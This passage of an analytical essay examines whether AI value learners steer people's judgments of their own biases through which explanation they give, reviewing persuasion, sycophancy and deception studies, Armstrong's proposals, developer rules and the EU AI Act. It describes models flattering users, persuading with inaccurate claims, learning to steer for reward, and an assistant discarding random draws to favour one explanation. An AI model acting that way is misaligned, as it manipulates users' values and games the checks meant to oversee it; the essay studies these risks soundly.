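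All of this concerns groups, but a value learner usually has to decide about one person, and it can't give her both explanations independently. If the buyer hears about her irritation first, she will already know about it when she hears about her principles. The learner could then find out whether she changes her mind again, but not what she would have said if it had begun with her principles.

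## Do explanations from language models change how people judge?

Economists and psychologists supplied the explanations in the experiments on people's own biases. A value learner built today would probably use a language model, which can write a new explanation for each person in seconds. Researchers have tested how models affect people's judgements of news articles, their beliefs about facts and their political attitudes. These results need separate treatment because the way to tell a good change of mind from a bad one differs between them. People can look up a fact or compare their rating of an article's bias with an expert's, but they have no outside standard for checking their values.

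### Judging bias in the news

The experiments closest to the explanation test are about bias in other people's writing. In *Plausibility Machines* (2026), Martin Wessel, Smi Hinterreiter and colleagues asked 504 American adults to read a news article and rate how biased it was. Some then read an expert's explanation of its bias, some read a language model's, and a control group read neither. The researchers did not tell participants who had written the explanations. Everyone then rated the article again.

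The explanations changed people's ratings and, overall, brought them closer to expert ratings. Only the model's explanations significantly increased the amount of bias people saw. When an article had little or no bias, readers of the model's explanation tended to see too much, which moved their ratings away from the experts'. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the model's instructions, because a model told to identify bias will identify some, however little there is. The human explanations were more cautious and more accurate overall. The paper is still under review, and it reports the errors on low-bias articles as a descriptive pattern.

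A developer could easily give a model the same kind of instruction in an explanation test. If the developer asks which bias explains the buyer's €4 discount for rudeness, the model will probably name one.

Whether such a model helps on balance depends on how many of a person's habits are biases. Suppose 20 of her 100 habits are biases and 80 are preferences. Unaided, she recognises half of the biases and wrongly disowns 5% of the preferences, so she judges 10 + 76 = 86 habits correctly. With the model's explanations, she recognises 90% of the biases but wrongly disowns 20% of the preferences, so she judges 18 + 64 = 82 correctly. If 80 of her habits were biases and 20 were preferences, the same explanations would raise the number she judges correctly from 59 to 88. An average improvement across a set of news articles is therefore little evidence that the explanations would help someone whose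 habits are mostly preferences.

The buyer may be more willing to defend her own behaviour than a reader is to defend a journalist's article, but *Plausibility Machines* offers only a weak hint about this. Readers who shared an article's politics saw more bias in it after a model's explanation, but not after a human's. Their sympathy for the article didn't make them resist the model's explanation, although they may simply have noticed less bias to begin with.

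*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how individual answers change. The researchers asked 124 online workers to each classify three short news items as left, centre or right, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and answered again. The researchers compared all the labels with the publishers' usual political leanings, which GPT-4o matched only about half the time, so participants had many chances to reject a doubtful explanation.

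| | Model matched the publisher's leaning | Model did not match it |
|---|---|---|
| People who matched it before the explanation | 68% | 26% |
| People who matched it afterwards | 76% | 18% |
| Average rise in confidence | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Participants changed 51 of their 372 answers. Nineteen changes brought their answers into line with the publisher's leaning and 19 took them out of line, so participants were no closer to it overall, but they were more confident. Longer explanations had more effect. People changed 20% of their answers after a three-point explanation and 8% after a single sentence. When they initially disagreed with the model, they adopted its label in 32 of 76 cases after the longer explanation and in 10 of 68 after the shorter one.

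Because every explanation came with a label, some participants may have deferred to the label and ignored the reasons. Explanations might have less effect in a test that leaves the verdict to the person, unless they contain a word such as "bias" that reveals the verdict.

However, removing loaded words may not be enough to make an explanation neutral. In one experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced emotive words in partisan news with milder ones without changing the story. This had no detectable effect on how biased or trustworthy conservative readers found the news. The paper concludes that readers respond mainly to how an argument frames its subject. If the same is true of explanations, whether the learner mentions the buyer's irritation or her principles matters more than whether it calls the irritation a "mood effect" or a "bad mood".

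### Changing beliefs about facts

Models can change factual beliefs even when people have reason to distrust them. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in December 2025 and January 2026 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model had three rounds of conversation to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists, and had to remain truthful.

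Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely gave up the misconception dropped from 34% to 22%. The warning also made participants write and argue more.

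Most of the persuasion survived a warning that questioned the model's neutrality. The drop in persuasion was a loss in this case, because the model was arguing for the expert view. A warning of this kind makes people resist good and bad explanations alike. The warning also relied on party loyalty. Both party warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than a general message that models have biases in no particular direction, which their developers try to correct. A shopping assistant's explanation of a discount has no obvious link to a political party, so the general message is probably the better guide to how a warning would work there.

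An earlier study by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, looked at explanations for wrong answers. It used GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. The 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received the AI's feedback and could then revise their ratings. About half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason for it.

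The version published the following year, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the 589 people who rated headlines. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably less affected. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict had less effect on belief in false headlines, but not detectably less on belief in true ones.

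Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not planned to make this comparison. The difference may arise because honest feedback often confirms what people already think, which leaves less to change.

Classifying explanations as honest or deceptive can be hard even for factual claims, because someone has to know the right answer first. In the 2024 materials, the researchers mistakenly counted the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, so they classed as deceptive an explanation that correctly said it is bright orange, for visibility after a crash.

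These experiments compare correct explanations with incorrect ones, but steering can happen even when every explanation is correct. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of which explanation is chosen. People rated how plausible an answer to a question was, from impossible to very likely. Some saw a model's argument for the answer, some saw an argument against it and some saw both. The arguments changed how people rated the same answer. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study, so comparing the groups that saw opposing arguments is more reliable than comparing either group with people who saw none. Researchers could test steering by replacing the answer with something the participant had done.

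### Political attitudes and donations

Views about policy combine factual beliefs with values, and models can now change these views more than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

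In the first two studies, the models raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters raised it by 8 points and ordinary people by 5. After the debaters had about eight hours to practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, they raised it by nearly 10.

The models seem to be more persuasive because they supply more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were wrong. Longer explanations also had more effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A learner could therefore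 steer people by explaining one cause at length and another briefly.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months can't come only from participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That is a fair inference about the remaining 1.9 points, but it doesn't show what produced the 11 points that faded. People might have yielded to the model for a while, or been convinced and then forgotten the reasons.

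For a value learner, the timing matters whichever explanation is correct. If it records a verdict straight after its own explanation, it captures the person's view when the explanation's influence is strongest. She may then drift back to her earlier view while the learner keeps acting on the recorded one. Donations are similar, because the person gives the money before the influence fades. In another of the experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised the average gift by 21 pence over a neutral conversation, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

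None of this shows that the models changed anyone's values, because someone can change their mind about a policy after learning its cost and still care about the same things. The models also had instructions to persuade, unlike an explainer in the explanation test, though that explainer might still benefit from a particular verdict.

### Judging one's own conduct

The best evidence on how models affect people's judgements of themselves comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model for eight rounds. One version of the model affirmed what the user had done and the other did not.

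People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Everyone talked to one version or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the affirming version raised people's opinion of their conduct or the other version lowered it. It does show that a short conversation can affect how people judge their own actions long afterwards.

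In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues also found that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Likewise, a model that mentions only the buyer's principles leaves out how the vendor might see the exchange and the possibility that he was having a terrible day.

Participants rated the affirming version's answers as better and were more willing to use that version again. This supports the suspicion that training on users' ratings would favour explanations that flatter users. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

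The news experiment and this one suggest opposite tendencies. In *Plausibility Machines*, a model that had to explain bias found too much of it, while models that users ask for personal advice tend to find too little fault with those users. A developer's prompt might therefore matter more than any fixed slant in the model. The same shopping assistant may lean towards "bias" if its instructions are to look for biases in a customer's spending, and towards "preference" if the buyer asks whether she was wrong to offer the rude vendor less.

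### What people already ask chatbots to decide

People also ask chatbots for moral judgements outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Among other things, the researchers looked for people handing their moral judgements over to Claude, which creates a risk that its values will override theirs.

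Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% for software development.

Sharma and colleagues then examined 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' value judgements. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong". They most often wanted a judgement of someone else, and next most often of their own behaviour. They rarely pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the ones with at least a moderate risk of distortion received more approval than average.

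The researchers found no case in which a conversation had demonstrably led someone to a value judgement that was not their own. They acknowledge that their method was very unlikely to find one, because it depended on users expressing regret in the same conversation. It would be even less likely to detect steering of an underdetermined value, because the user would have no earlier view to regret giving up.

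In these conversations users ask what to think. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied something closer to value learning, where a model tells people what they already value. Twenty participants exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month. Then, in a two-hour interview, they saw what a model had inferred about their values and how it justified its conclusions. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values.

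Although participants found the model's account of their values convincing, its predictions agreed only moderately with their answers to a standard questionnaire about values. It tended to overestimate how much they cared about independence and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. Participants objected when the model read too much into a remark or missed a cultural nuance, so they did not accept everything it said. But with 20 people and no comparison group, the study can't show whether a different account of their values would have convinced them equally well.

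### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether people stand by their own biased behaviour after a model explains the bias to them. The news experiments use similar explanations, and the sycophancy experiment has people make similar judgments about themselves. A direct test could combine the two, using the rude vendor case.

A few weeks before the experiment, participants would say how they think people should treat each other in business, among answers to many unrelated questions. They would then make real offers for identical boxes of chocolates in text chats with several sellers, some polite and some rude. This would measure how much less each person offered rude sellers, so that nobody had to explain an influence that might not exist. Participants would also rate their mood and how appetising the chocolates looked. The researchers could then select people whose lower offers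 had two well-supported explanations, that irritation had made the chocolates less appealing and that they disliked rewarding rudeness.

A language model would write the explanations, and the researchers would assign participants to groups at random.

| What participants receive | What the group would show |
|---|---|
| An explanation that mentions only irritation | How many disown the discount after hearing the case for "bias" |
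| An explanation that mentions only principles | How many disown it after hearing the case for "preference" |
| Both explanations, in either order | Whether hearing both leaves an effect of order |
| No explanation, only the question | How people answer without any explanation |
| Whatever explanation the model chooses | Which way the model leans without guidance |

The first two explanations should be the same length and make the same number of claims, since both factors seem to affect persuasion. Neither should use the word "bias" or state a verdict, and independent readers should confirm that the two are equally believable.

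Participants would then say whether they endorsed the discount, rejected it or had no view, and how confident they were. They would also name the price they now wanted to pay, and an assistant would buy chocolates with their money on that basis. Weeks later, someone who didn't know which explanation they had heard would ask them again.

The same participants should also judge two easier cases, a price that depended on random digits and a price that depended on taste. If explanations changed people's judgments of the vendor but not of the two easier cases, steering would be a problem mainly where people have no firm view. If explanations could make people defend the price that depended on random digits, the explanation test would be unreliable even where it ought to work best.

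The experiment can be small if the effect is large. If 80% of people disowned the discount after one explanation and 30% after the other, as in the shopping assistant's case, about 20 people in each group would probably be enough. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% would take nearly 400 in each group, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference.

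A second stage could test whether a model learns to steer. Researchers would train it to explain the discount and then shop for the participant, and reward it for how well it met the standard she had chosen. The standard that goes with "bias" would be easier to meet in half of the training runs, and the one that goes with "preference" would be easier in the other half. If the trained models favoured whichever explanation led to the easier standard, the reward would be causing the steering. If they favoured the same explanation in both halves, the slant would more likely come from earlier training.

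## Can limits on what the AI asks and says prevent steering?

A developer could restrict the assistant now instead of waiting for such an experiment. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed limits ranging from keeping its questions short to having it ask nothing.

### Short questions

People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone concentrating on explaining an idea isn't thinking about politics or music, though a question would bring their views on either to mind at once. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong tries to define a person's values by the preferences such questions would bring out, while changing the person as little as possible.

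A hypothetical, in Armstrong's sense, is a short intervention that makes someone picture a situation and judge it. It could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. The person has to think about the situation but doesn't have to answer. Each judgement compares two situations, such as a friend knowing about an affair and that friend believing a lie about it. The sign of the judgement shows which situation the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. Let *H* be the set of short interventions that could come first in some period, say a week, and *M* the set of judgements the person might make. Armstrong is interested in the map from *H* to *M*, which pairs every possible first intervention with the judgement it would produce.

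Each intervention is brief, which leaves little room for argument, and it comes first, so no earlier question has influenced how the person reacts. The AI also carries out almost none of these interventions, because nobody could ask one person a vast number of questions and have each come first. It has to estimate her reactions from what else it knows about her.

An AI can lose the incentive to rig its learning if it estimates a person's reactions instead of producing them. A shopping assistant that actually questions the buyer can choose whether to explain her irritation or her principles. But if its designers define her values by her reactions during a week before it started work, the assistant can discover those reactions but not change them, so the learning is uninfluenceable. This protection ends if the designers keep moving the week forward to keep up with her changing tastes, because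 the assistant could then influence her this week and estimate the result next week.

The wording of the questions can still steer the result. Armstrong expects people's answers to hypotheticals to contradict each other depending on who asks, how and when, more than their answers to everyday questions do. For example, the buyer could be asked "Should an insult change how good chocolates look to you?" and "Should a man who insults you get the full price?" She may well answer no to both, which makes her discount a mistake by the first answer and deliberate by the second. Suppose the designers list ten questions about the discount, seven like the first and three like the second. If she reacts the same way throughout, 70% of her reactions count towards "bias", but only 30% would if the proportions were reversed. The choice of questions now has the effect that the choice of explanation had before.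 Armstrong points out that the contradictions follow a pattern and therefore carry information, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh them.

Keeping explanations short seems to weaken steering but not stop it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on news items, even one-sentence explanations changed some answers, though fewer than longer ones did. The AI's estimates are also hard to check, because only one real question can come first each week. The AI could therefore compare at most 52 estimates a year with the buyer's actual reactions.

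Relying on first reactions can preserve a bias, because the first reaction may be the biased one. Applied to the 1948 survey about foreign reporters, the rule would keep only people's answers to whichever question they heard first. By those answers, 90% wanted Communist countries to admit American reporters and 37% wanted the United States to admit Communist ones. If the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people wanted access for American reporters that they would not have given Communist ones. Some of them would probably have called that a prejudice if they had thought about fairness, but the rule excludes answers given after the other question, which would have reminded them of it. Second thoughts can also improve on first ones without any persuasion. Breig and Feldman's participants became more consistent just by choosing again.

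Armstrong allows a week instead of an instant because he accepts that not every moment suits reflection. But the buyer may react one way while the vendor is still shouting and another way on a quiet evening in the same week, and the definition doesn't specify which reaction counts.

Hypotheticals can also raise problems that a person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. Armstrong compares this to the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice they could have made differently, he answered that they do a bit of both. If a person's existing values don't settle the question, their initial reaction may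 be the first view they have ever had on the subject, and another short question would have produced a different one.

Meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change, need a separate filter. Some are conditional, such as "If I hear a convincing argument that something is good, I want to prefer it." Taken literally, this would defeat the scheme, because an AI that could argue convincingly for anything could claim the person's consent to everything. Armstrong therefore counts a conditional meta-preference only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person would trigger it. He would also give it more weight if it fits a consistent picture of who the person is or wants to be.

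Suppose the buyer wants to ignore any mood that affects her prices. One sentence about how she rated the chocolates after the insult would trigger that wish, so the wish counts. It wouldn't count if she needed a two-hour conversation to be convinced. The filter also excludes good reasons that take a long time to give. Someone who stops eating meat after a year of reading may care more about that change of mind than about any of her first reactions, but a short stream of information could not have produced it.

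Limits on what the AI asks and says rest on the normative assumption that people's values lie closer to their unprompted reactions than to the views they reach after long discussion. Designers who assumed the opposite would want long conversations and would have to accept the influence that comes with them.

### Limits on content

A rule that the AI may say only true things would still let it choose which true explanations to give. But the rule would stop it from telling donors that a photograph had swayed them merely because published psychology suggests that photographs sway people. The AI would first need evidence that the photograph had affected these particular donors.

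Requiring the AI to give both sides keeps it from leaving one out, but it can still state one badly. The buyer paid rude vendors less at the market but full price by email. If she heard both the explanation that she was irritated in the heat of the moment and the one about face-to-face courtesy, she would adopt the second and say "preference".

An assistant that gains from "bias" can keep the irritation account and replace the other one. It tells her that she may object to rewarding rude people in general. Someone with that objection would have produced her record only one time in seven. Her prior for "preference" was 0.7, so even if a bias could not have produced the record, this account has a fit of 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1, against 0.4 for the irritation account. She will reject it, adopt the irritation account and put the probability of "bias" at 0.75. She has heard a case for each verdict, but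 the assistant chose a weak case for "preference".

The rule also requires someone to decide what the sides are. Four statements about the buyer's discount were true of her, and the assistant could present them in 24 orders. If she disowns the discount, the cause the assistant set against her principles can determine whether she settles on €10 a box or €6. There is little evidence that balance protects people. In the Osnabrück gambling experiments, participants who also read a defence of their own choice were about as likely to abandon it as those who read only the case against it.

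Disclosing how the learner selects its explanations does more to prevent steering, at least for a careful listener. If the buyer knows that the learner mentions every quirk it finds and nothing else, she can treat its silence as evidence that it found none, and its selection no longer shifts her belief on average.

Disclosure doesn't help when the learner steers by choosing what to investigate. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor sways a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Disclosure is also hard for ordinary listeners to use. Few answers in Aina and Schneider's experiment matched the correct calculation, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a model kept most of its persuasive effect despite a strong warning of political bias. If the assistant steers by habit, its developer may not know of any selection rule to disclose.

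### Asking people how they want to be influenced

Rules about content treat everyone alike, but people differ in what influence they welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system can't distinguish a welcome change from manipulation without knowing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that slowly changed that taste would be helpful, while one that strengthened somebody's guilty pleasure might not be.

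Purely causal safeguards do not distinguish manipulation from preference changes that the user wanted. In one safeguard that Ashton and Franklin discuss, the recommender works from the preferences a user would have had without ever using it. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but it also disregards the changes the user wanted.

Their alternative is for the system to predict how a recommendation might change someone and ask for consent before making it, much as film classifications warn viewers. This is awkward for explanations of bias. A classification can mention violence without showing any, but an assistant that asks "May I tell you how your mood affected the price?" has already told the buyer that it did. She would have to give general consent beforehand. For example, she might agree to hear about her moods but not about how she compares with other customers, or ask for explanations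 only when she has time to think.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could obey people's meta-preferences and still manipulate them, by changing the meta-preferences first. They leave open how easy that would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. But this stability only helps people who already have a relevant meta-preference. The buyer has probably never considered how an assistant should explain her discount, so her answer may also depend on how the assistant asks.

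The method assumes that a meta-preference outranks the preference it concerns. But if someone enjoys a film and wishes they didn't, the enjoyment isn't obviously the bias, since the wish might come from snobbery.

### The developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that bear on steering. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI commits not to let anyone use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. For everyday use, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and be objective by default.

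A ban on agendas applies to an assistant that explains the buyer's irritation because "bias" earns it a higher score, but it applies poorly if the assistant does so out of habit, since a habit isn't an agenda. Objectivity helps establish facts about her behaviour, such as how much of the discount came from irritation, but it can't settle a question of value on which she has no view.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including human agency. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the firmest commitments unchanged. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. This rule, which is aimed at flattery, would stop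 the assistant from attributing the discount to the buyer's high standards just because she would enjoy that explanation.

The revised Spec also covers what happens after a verdict. In an example that Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. A shopping assistant that followed the example would tell the buyer, "I'm ignoring vendors' manners because you told me in March that they shouldn't matter." She could then correct her verdict if the explanation that led to it no longer influences her. This can shorten the effects of steering but doesn't prevent it, and it works only if she has an earlier view to return to or forms a new one.

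One new instruction could produce more explanation tests. thezvi reports that the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. If the buyer tells her assistant to avoid rude vendors, and it predicts that she would change her mind on reflection, it has to raise this with her, and its wording may decide her answer. Her request is a difficult case, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples give little guidance on such cases because several considerations already settle the answer.

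Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, addresses the choice of explanation more directly. Anthropic wants Claude never to create a false impression, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications. Suppose irritation and disapproval each account for €2 of the €4 discount. An assistant that followed this rule couldn't mention irritation alone, because the buyer would think it explained the whole discount.

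However, the rule covers only false impressions, and Anthropic elsewhere allows Claude to choose what to emphasise. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have acted differently, Claude may point out that hindsight gives a clarity they didn't have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. A buyer with an underdetermined value could know every relevant fact about her discount, and her answer could still depend on which fact came last. The rule wouldn't prevent this, because she would have no false impression.

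Anthropic's definition of manipulation leaves a similar gap. It covers influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and it treats sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments as legitimate. A true explanation of the discount is evidence, so sharing it counts as legitimate. Anthropic also says Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if it expects the person would be upset to find out. The buyer would surely be upset that her assistant mentioned her irritation to raise its score. She would probably not mind if it had mentioned the first cause it found, although her verdict could be the same in both cases.

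Publishing rules for a model also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and what their models do, and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

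### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act makes some manipulation by AI illegal. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examined the wording that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That wording bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also focuses on behaviour.

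Steering the buyer would probably not meet these conditions. The explanation is true, a habit of giving it isn't purposeful, and paying a euro too much for chocolates isn't significant harm. The harm could be significant if the assistant managed her savings or her medical care.

Franklin and colleagues object that the ban covers behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone wants without immediately affecting what they do, and the change could lead to harmful behaviour much later. They add that systems that learn preferences also tend to change them, because the system adapts to the person, the person's behaviour changes in response, and that behaviour then changes their preferences.

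The gap may be wider for an AI that learns a person's values. Once the buyer has given her verdict, the assistant does the shopping, so she may do nothing further that could count as distorted behaviour. A court might, however, treat the verdict itself as a decision.

To close the gap, Franklin and colleagues recommend that the Act also prohibit systems from purposefully and materially distorting people's preferences. This would cover an assistant that talked the buyer out of something she valued. But a preference can be called distorted only by comparison with an undistorted one, which a person with an underdetermined value doesn't have.

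Two of Franklin and colleagues' definitions might reach further. They support defining "subliminal" broadly, to include influence when a person is unlikely to notice how it works or how it affects their values, even if they are fully aware of the message. This definition would cover a buyer who reads a true explanation and doesn't suspect that another one would have reversed her answer. Regulators would still have to show that the influence made her less able to act on her values. Franklin and colleagues also hold that an informed decision requires the person to understand the AI's influence on it. The assistant would then have to warn her that its choice of explanation may be affecting her answer, though such disclosure has limited benefits.

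### Not asking at all

If every explanation of bias can steer a person's values, an AI trying to learn those values might do better to give no explanations and look inside the person for the difference between bias and preference. Armstrong worked out a simple version of this approach, using chocolate as the example.

An imaginary agent watches one of two film scenes before naming a price for a bar of chocolate. In the first scene, someone wonders what to pay for a bar like it, spins a wheel and gets either £0.01 or £100. In the second, someone eats the bar, which either contains nuts or doesn't. The agent offers £1 after the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after the high number or the nuts. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, but most people would call the wheel's effect a bias and the nuts' effect a taste.

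Armstrong supposes that the agent consists of a modeller and an assessor, which both receive everything the agent sees. The modeller sends the assessor a list of what it treats as relevant, and the assessor sends back a price. After the wheel scene, the modeller sends only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth. The assessor has also seen the wheel, so the number affects the price even though it was never on the modeller's list. After the other scene, the modeller sends the question and the information about the nuts.

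To judge from this whether an influence is a bias, Armstrong adds the normative assumption that whatever the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to what the agent values. An influence that bypasses the agent's model of the situation is therefore a bias. He also describes a second agent that behaves the same way but has the opposite internal structure.

| | Modeller passes on after the wheel scene | Modeller passes on after the nuts scene | What counts as the bias |
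|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like agent | The question | The question and whether there are nuts | The wheel |
| Reversed agent | The question and the number | The question | The nuts |

Armstrong accepts the verdict on the reversed agent, though he wouldn't call it human. Someone who watched only the two agents' choices couldn't tell them apart. The method uses information about what happens inside them, so it gets around the proof that behaviour can't reveal preferences.

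The method also applies to the rude vendor. If the buyer thinks "he's rude, so I'll offer six", his manners are part of her model and the discount is a preference. If she thinks only about what the chocolates are worth, but her irritation lowers her offer, the discount is a bias. In principle, an observer could even split the discount by working out what she would offer if his manners affected her price only through her model. If irritation and disapproval each take off €2, that price is €8. This is the right answer, and an observer who classed the whole discount as either a preference or a bias would miss it.

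But nobody can yet read a person's model from their brain in this way, and the assumption leads to mistakes in both directions. If someone notices a seller's accent and deliberately offers less, the accent is in their model, so the method would classify the prejudice as a preference even if they are ashamed of it. People also value some things without thinking about them. A customer may keep returning to a shop because the owner puts her at ease, but the method would classify this as a bias if she never considers it when deciding where to go.

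Armstrong's second approach uses the agent's beliefs about itself. Suppose a random number shifts the price an agent offers, but the agent doesn't account for the number when predicting its own future offers. The prediction is wrong, but Armstrong suggests treating it as a correct account of what the agent values, so the number's influence counts as a bias. This assumes that people know their own values better than they know their own behavior.

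The case is stronger if the agent acts on that picture. In another version, the agent can stop its future self from seeing the number, and it does so whenever it is aware of the number's effect, but not otherwise. Armstrong thinks it very justifiable to conclude that this agent opposes the effect, and so to classify the effect as a bias. Similarly, a person might ask a friend to remove the recommended price from a label before she makes an offer.

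This approach wrongly assumes that the self who plans ahead always speaks for the person, and that blocking an influence always means rejecting it. Someone may cross the street to avoid a charity collector because she knows that she would care and would give, in which case her planning self is protecting her from her own values. The buyer might order online to keep a vendor's rudeness from affecting her price, or because she hates rudeness, which would be a preference. People also change their minds about which self to trust. A philosopher who uses heroin might decide after some reflection that it gives him what he values, and after more reflection that it doesn't. Armstrong regards such cases as indeterminate in principle, though he thinks good judgements are possible in practice.

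An AI can affect the evidence for both of his approaches without asking about values. The agent in his example blocks the number only when it is aware of the effect, and people often need someone to make them aware. If an assistant tells the buyer about anchoring but not about irritation, she may protect herself only against anchoring, and the assistant would conclude that only anchoring is a bias. It could also put vendors' manners at the top of every listing, so that she begins to think about them when she sets a price. Her discount would then pass through her own model of the situation and count as a preference. Ashton and Franklin note that a recommender system trained for engagement has an incentive to change what people like, and such a system doesn't have to ask about their values either.

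## Does it help to randomize explanations or give the task to someone else?

Rules about questions and content still let the assistant choose among the explanations they permit. A developer could remove that choice by picking explanations at random or having someone else give them. The developer could also let the assistant keep the choice but change its reward so that it gains nothing by steering.

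### Picking the explanation at random

Suppose the developer writes a fixed menu of explanations for the rude-vendor discount, and each buyer gets one at random. If the menu contains only explanation A, about irritation, and explanation B, about principles, buyers will say "bias" 55% of the time, as they would with any explainer that uses the two equally often. The assistant can't change that figure, whether to raise its score or through a habit of favouring A.

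This works only if the assistant can't discard a draw. Suppose it sees the draw before it speaks and can postpone the conversation once, after which the computer draws again. It will postpone whenever the first draw is B. It then gives A three times in four, and the share of "bias" verdicts rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 67.5%. An assistant that could postpone without limit would give A every time.

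Randomizing also lets the developer measure how much the explanation matters. Survey researchers test the wording of a question this way with a split ballot, giving random halves of a sample different versions. With 100 buyers in each group, the developer could measure the 50-point gap between A and B to within about 12 points either way. A company with a million customers could detect a gap of less than one point, so it would notice steering that nobody intended, as long as the explanations responsible were among those being randomized.

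Choosing the explanation at random doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. If 80% of buyers say "bias" after explanation A and 30% after explanation B, at least half of all buyers would answer differently depending on which one they heard. Chance now decides their verdicts instead of the assistant's self-interest. That is fairer across the whole group, but each buyer's assistant still acts on an answer she might not have given if she had heard the other explanation.

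### Who writes the menu

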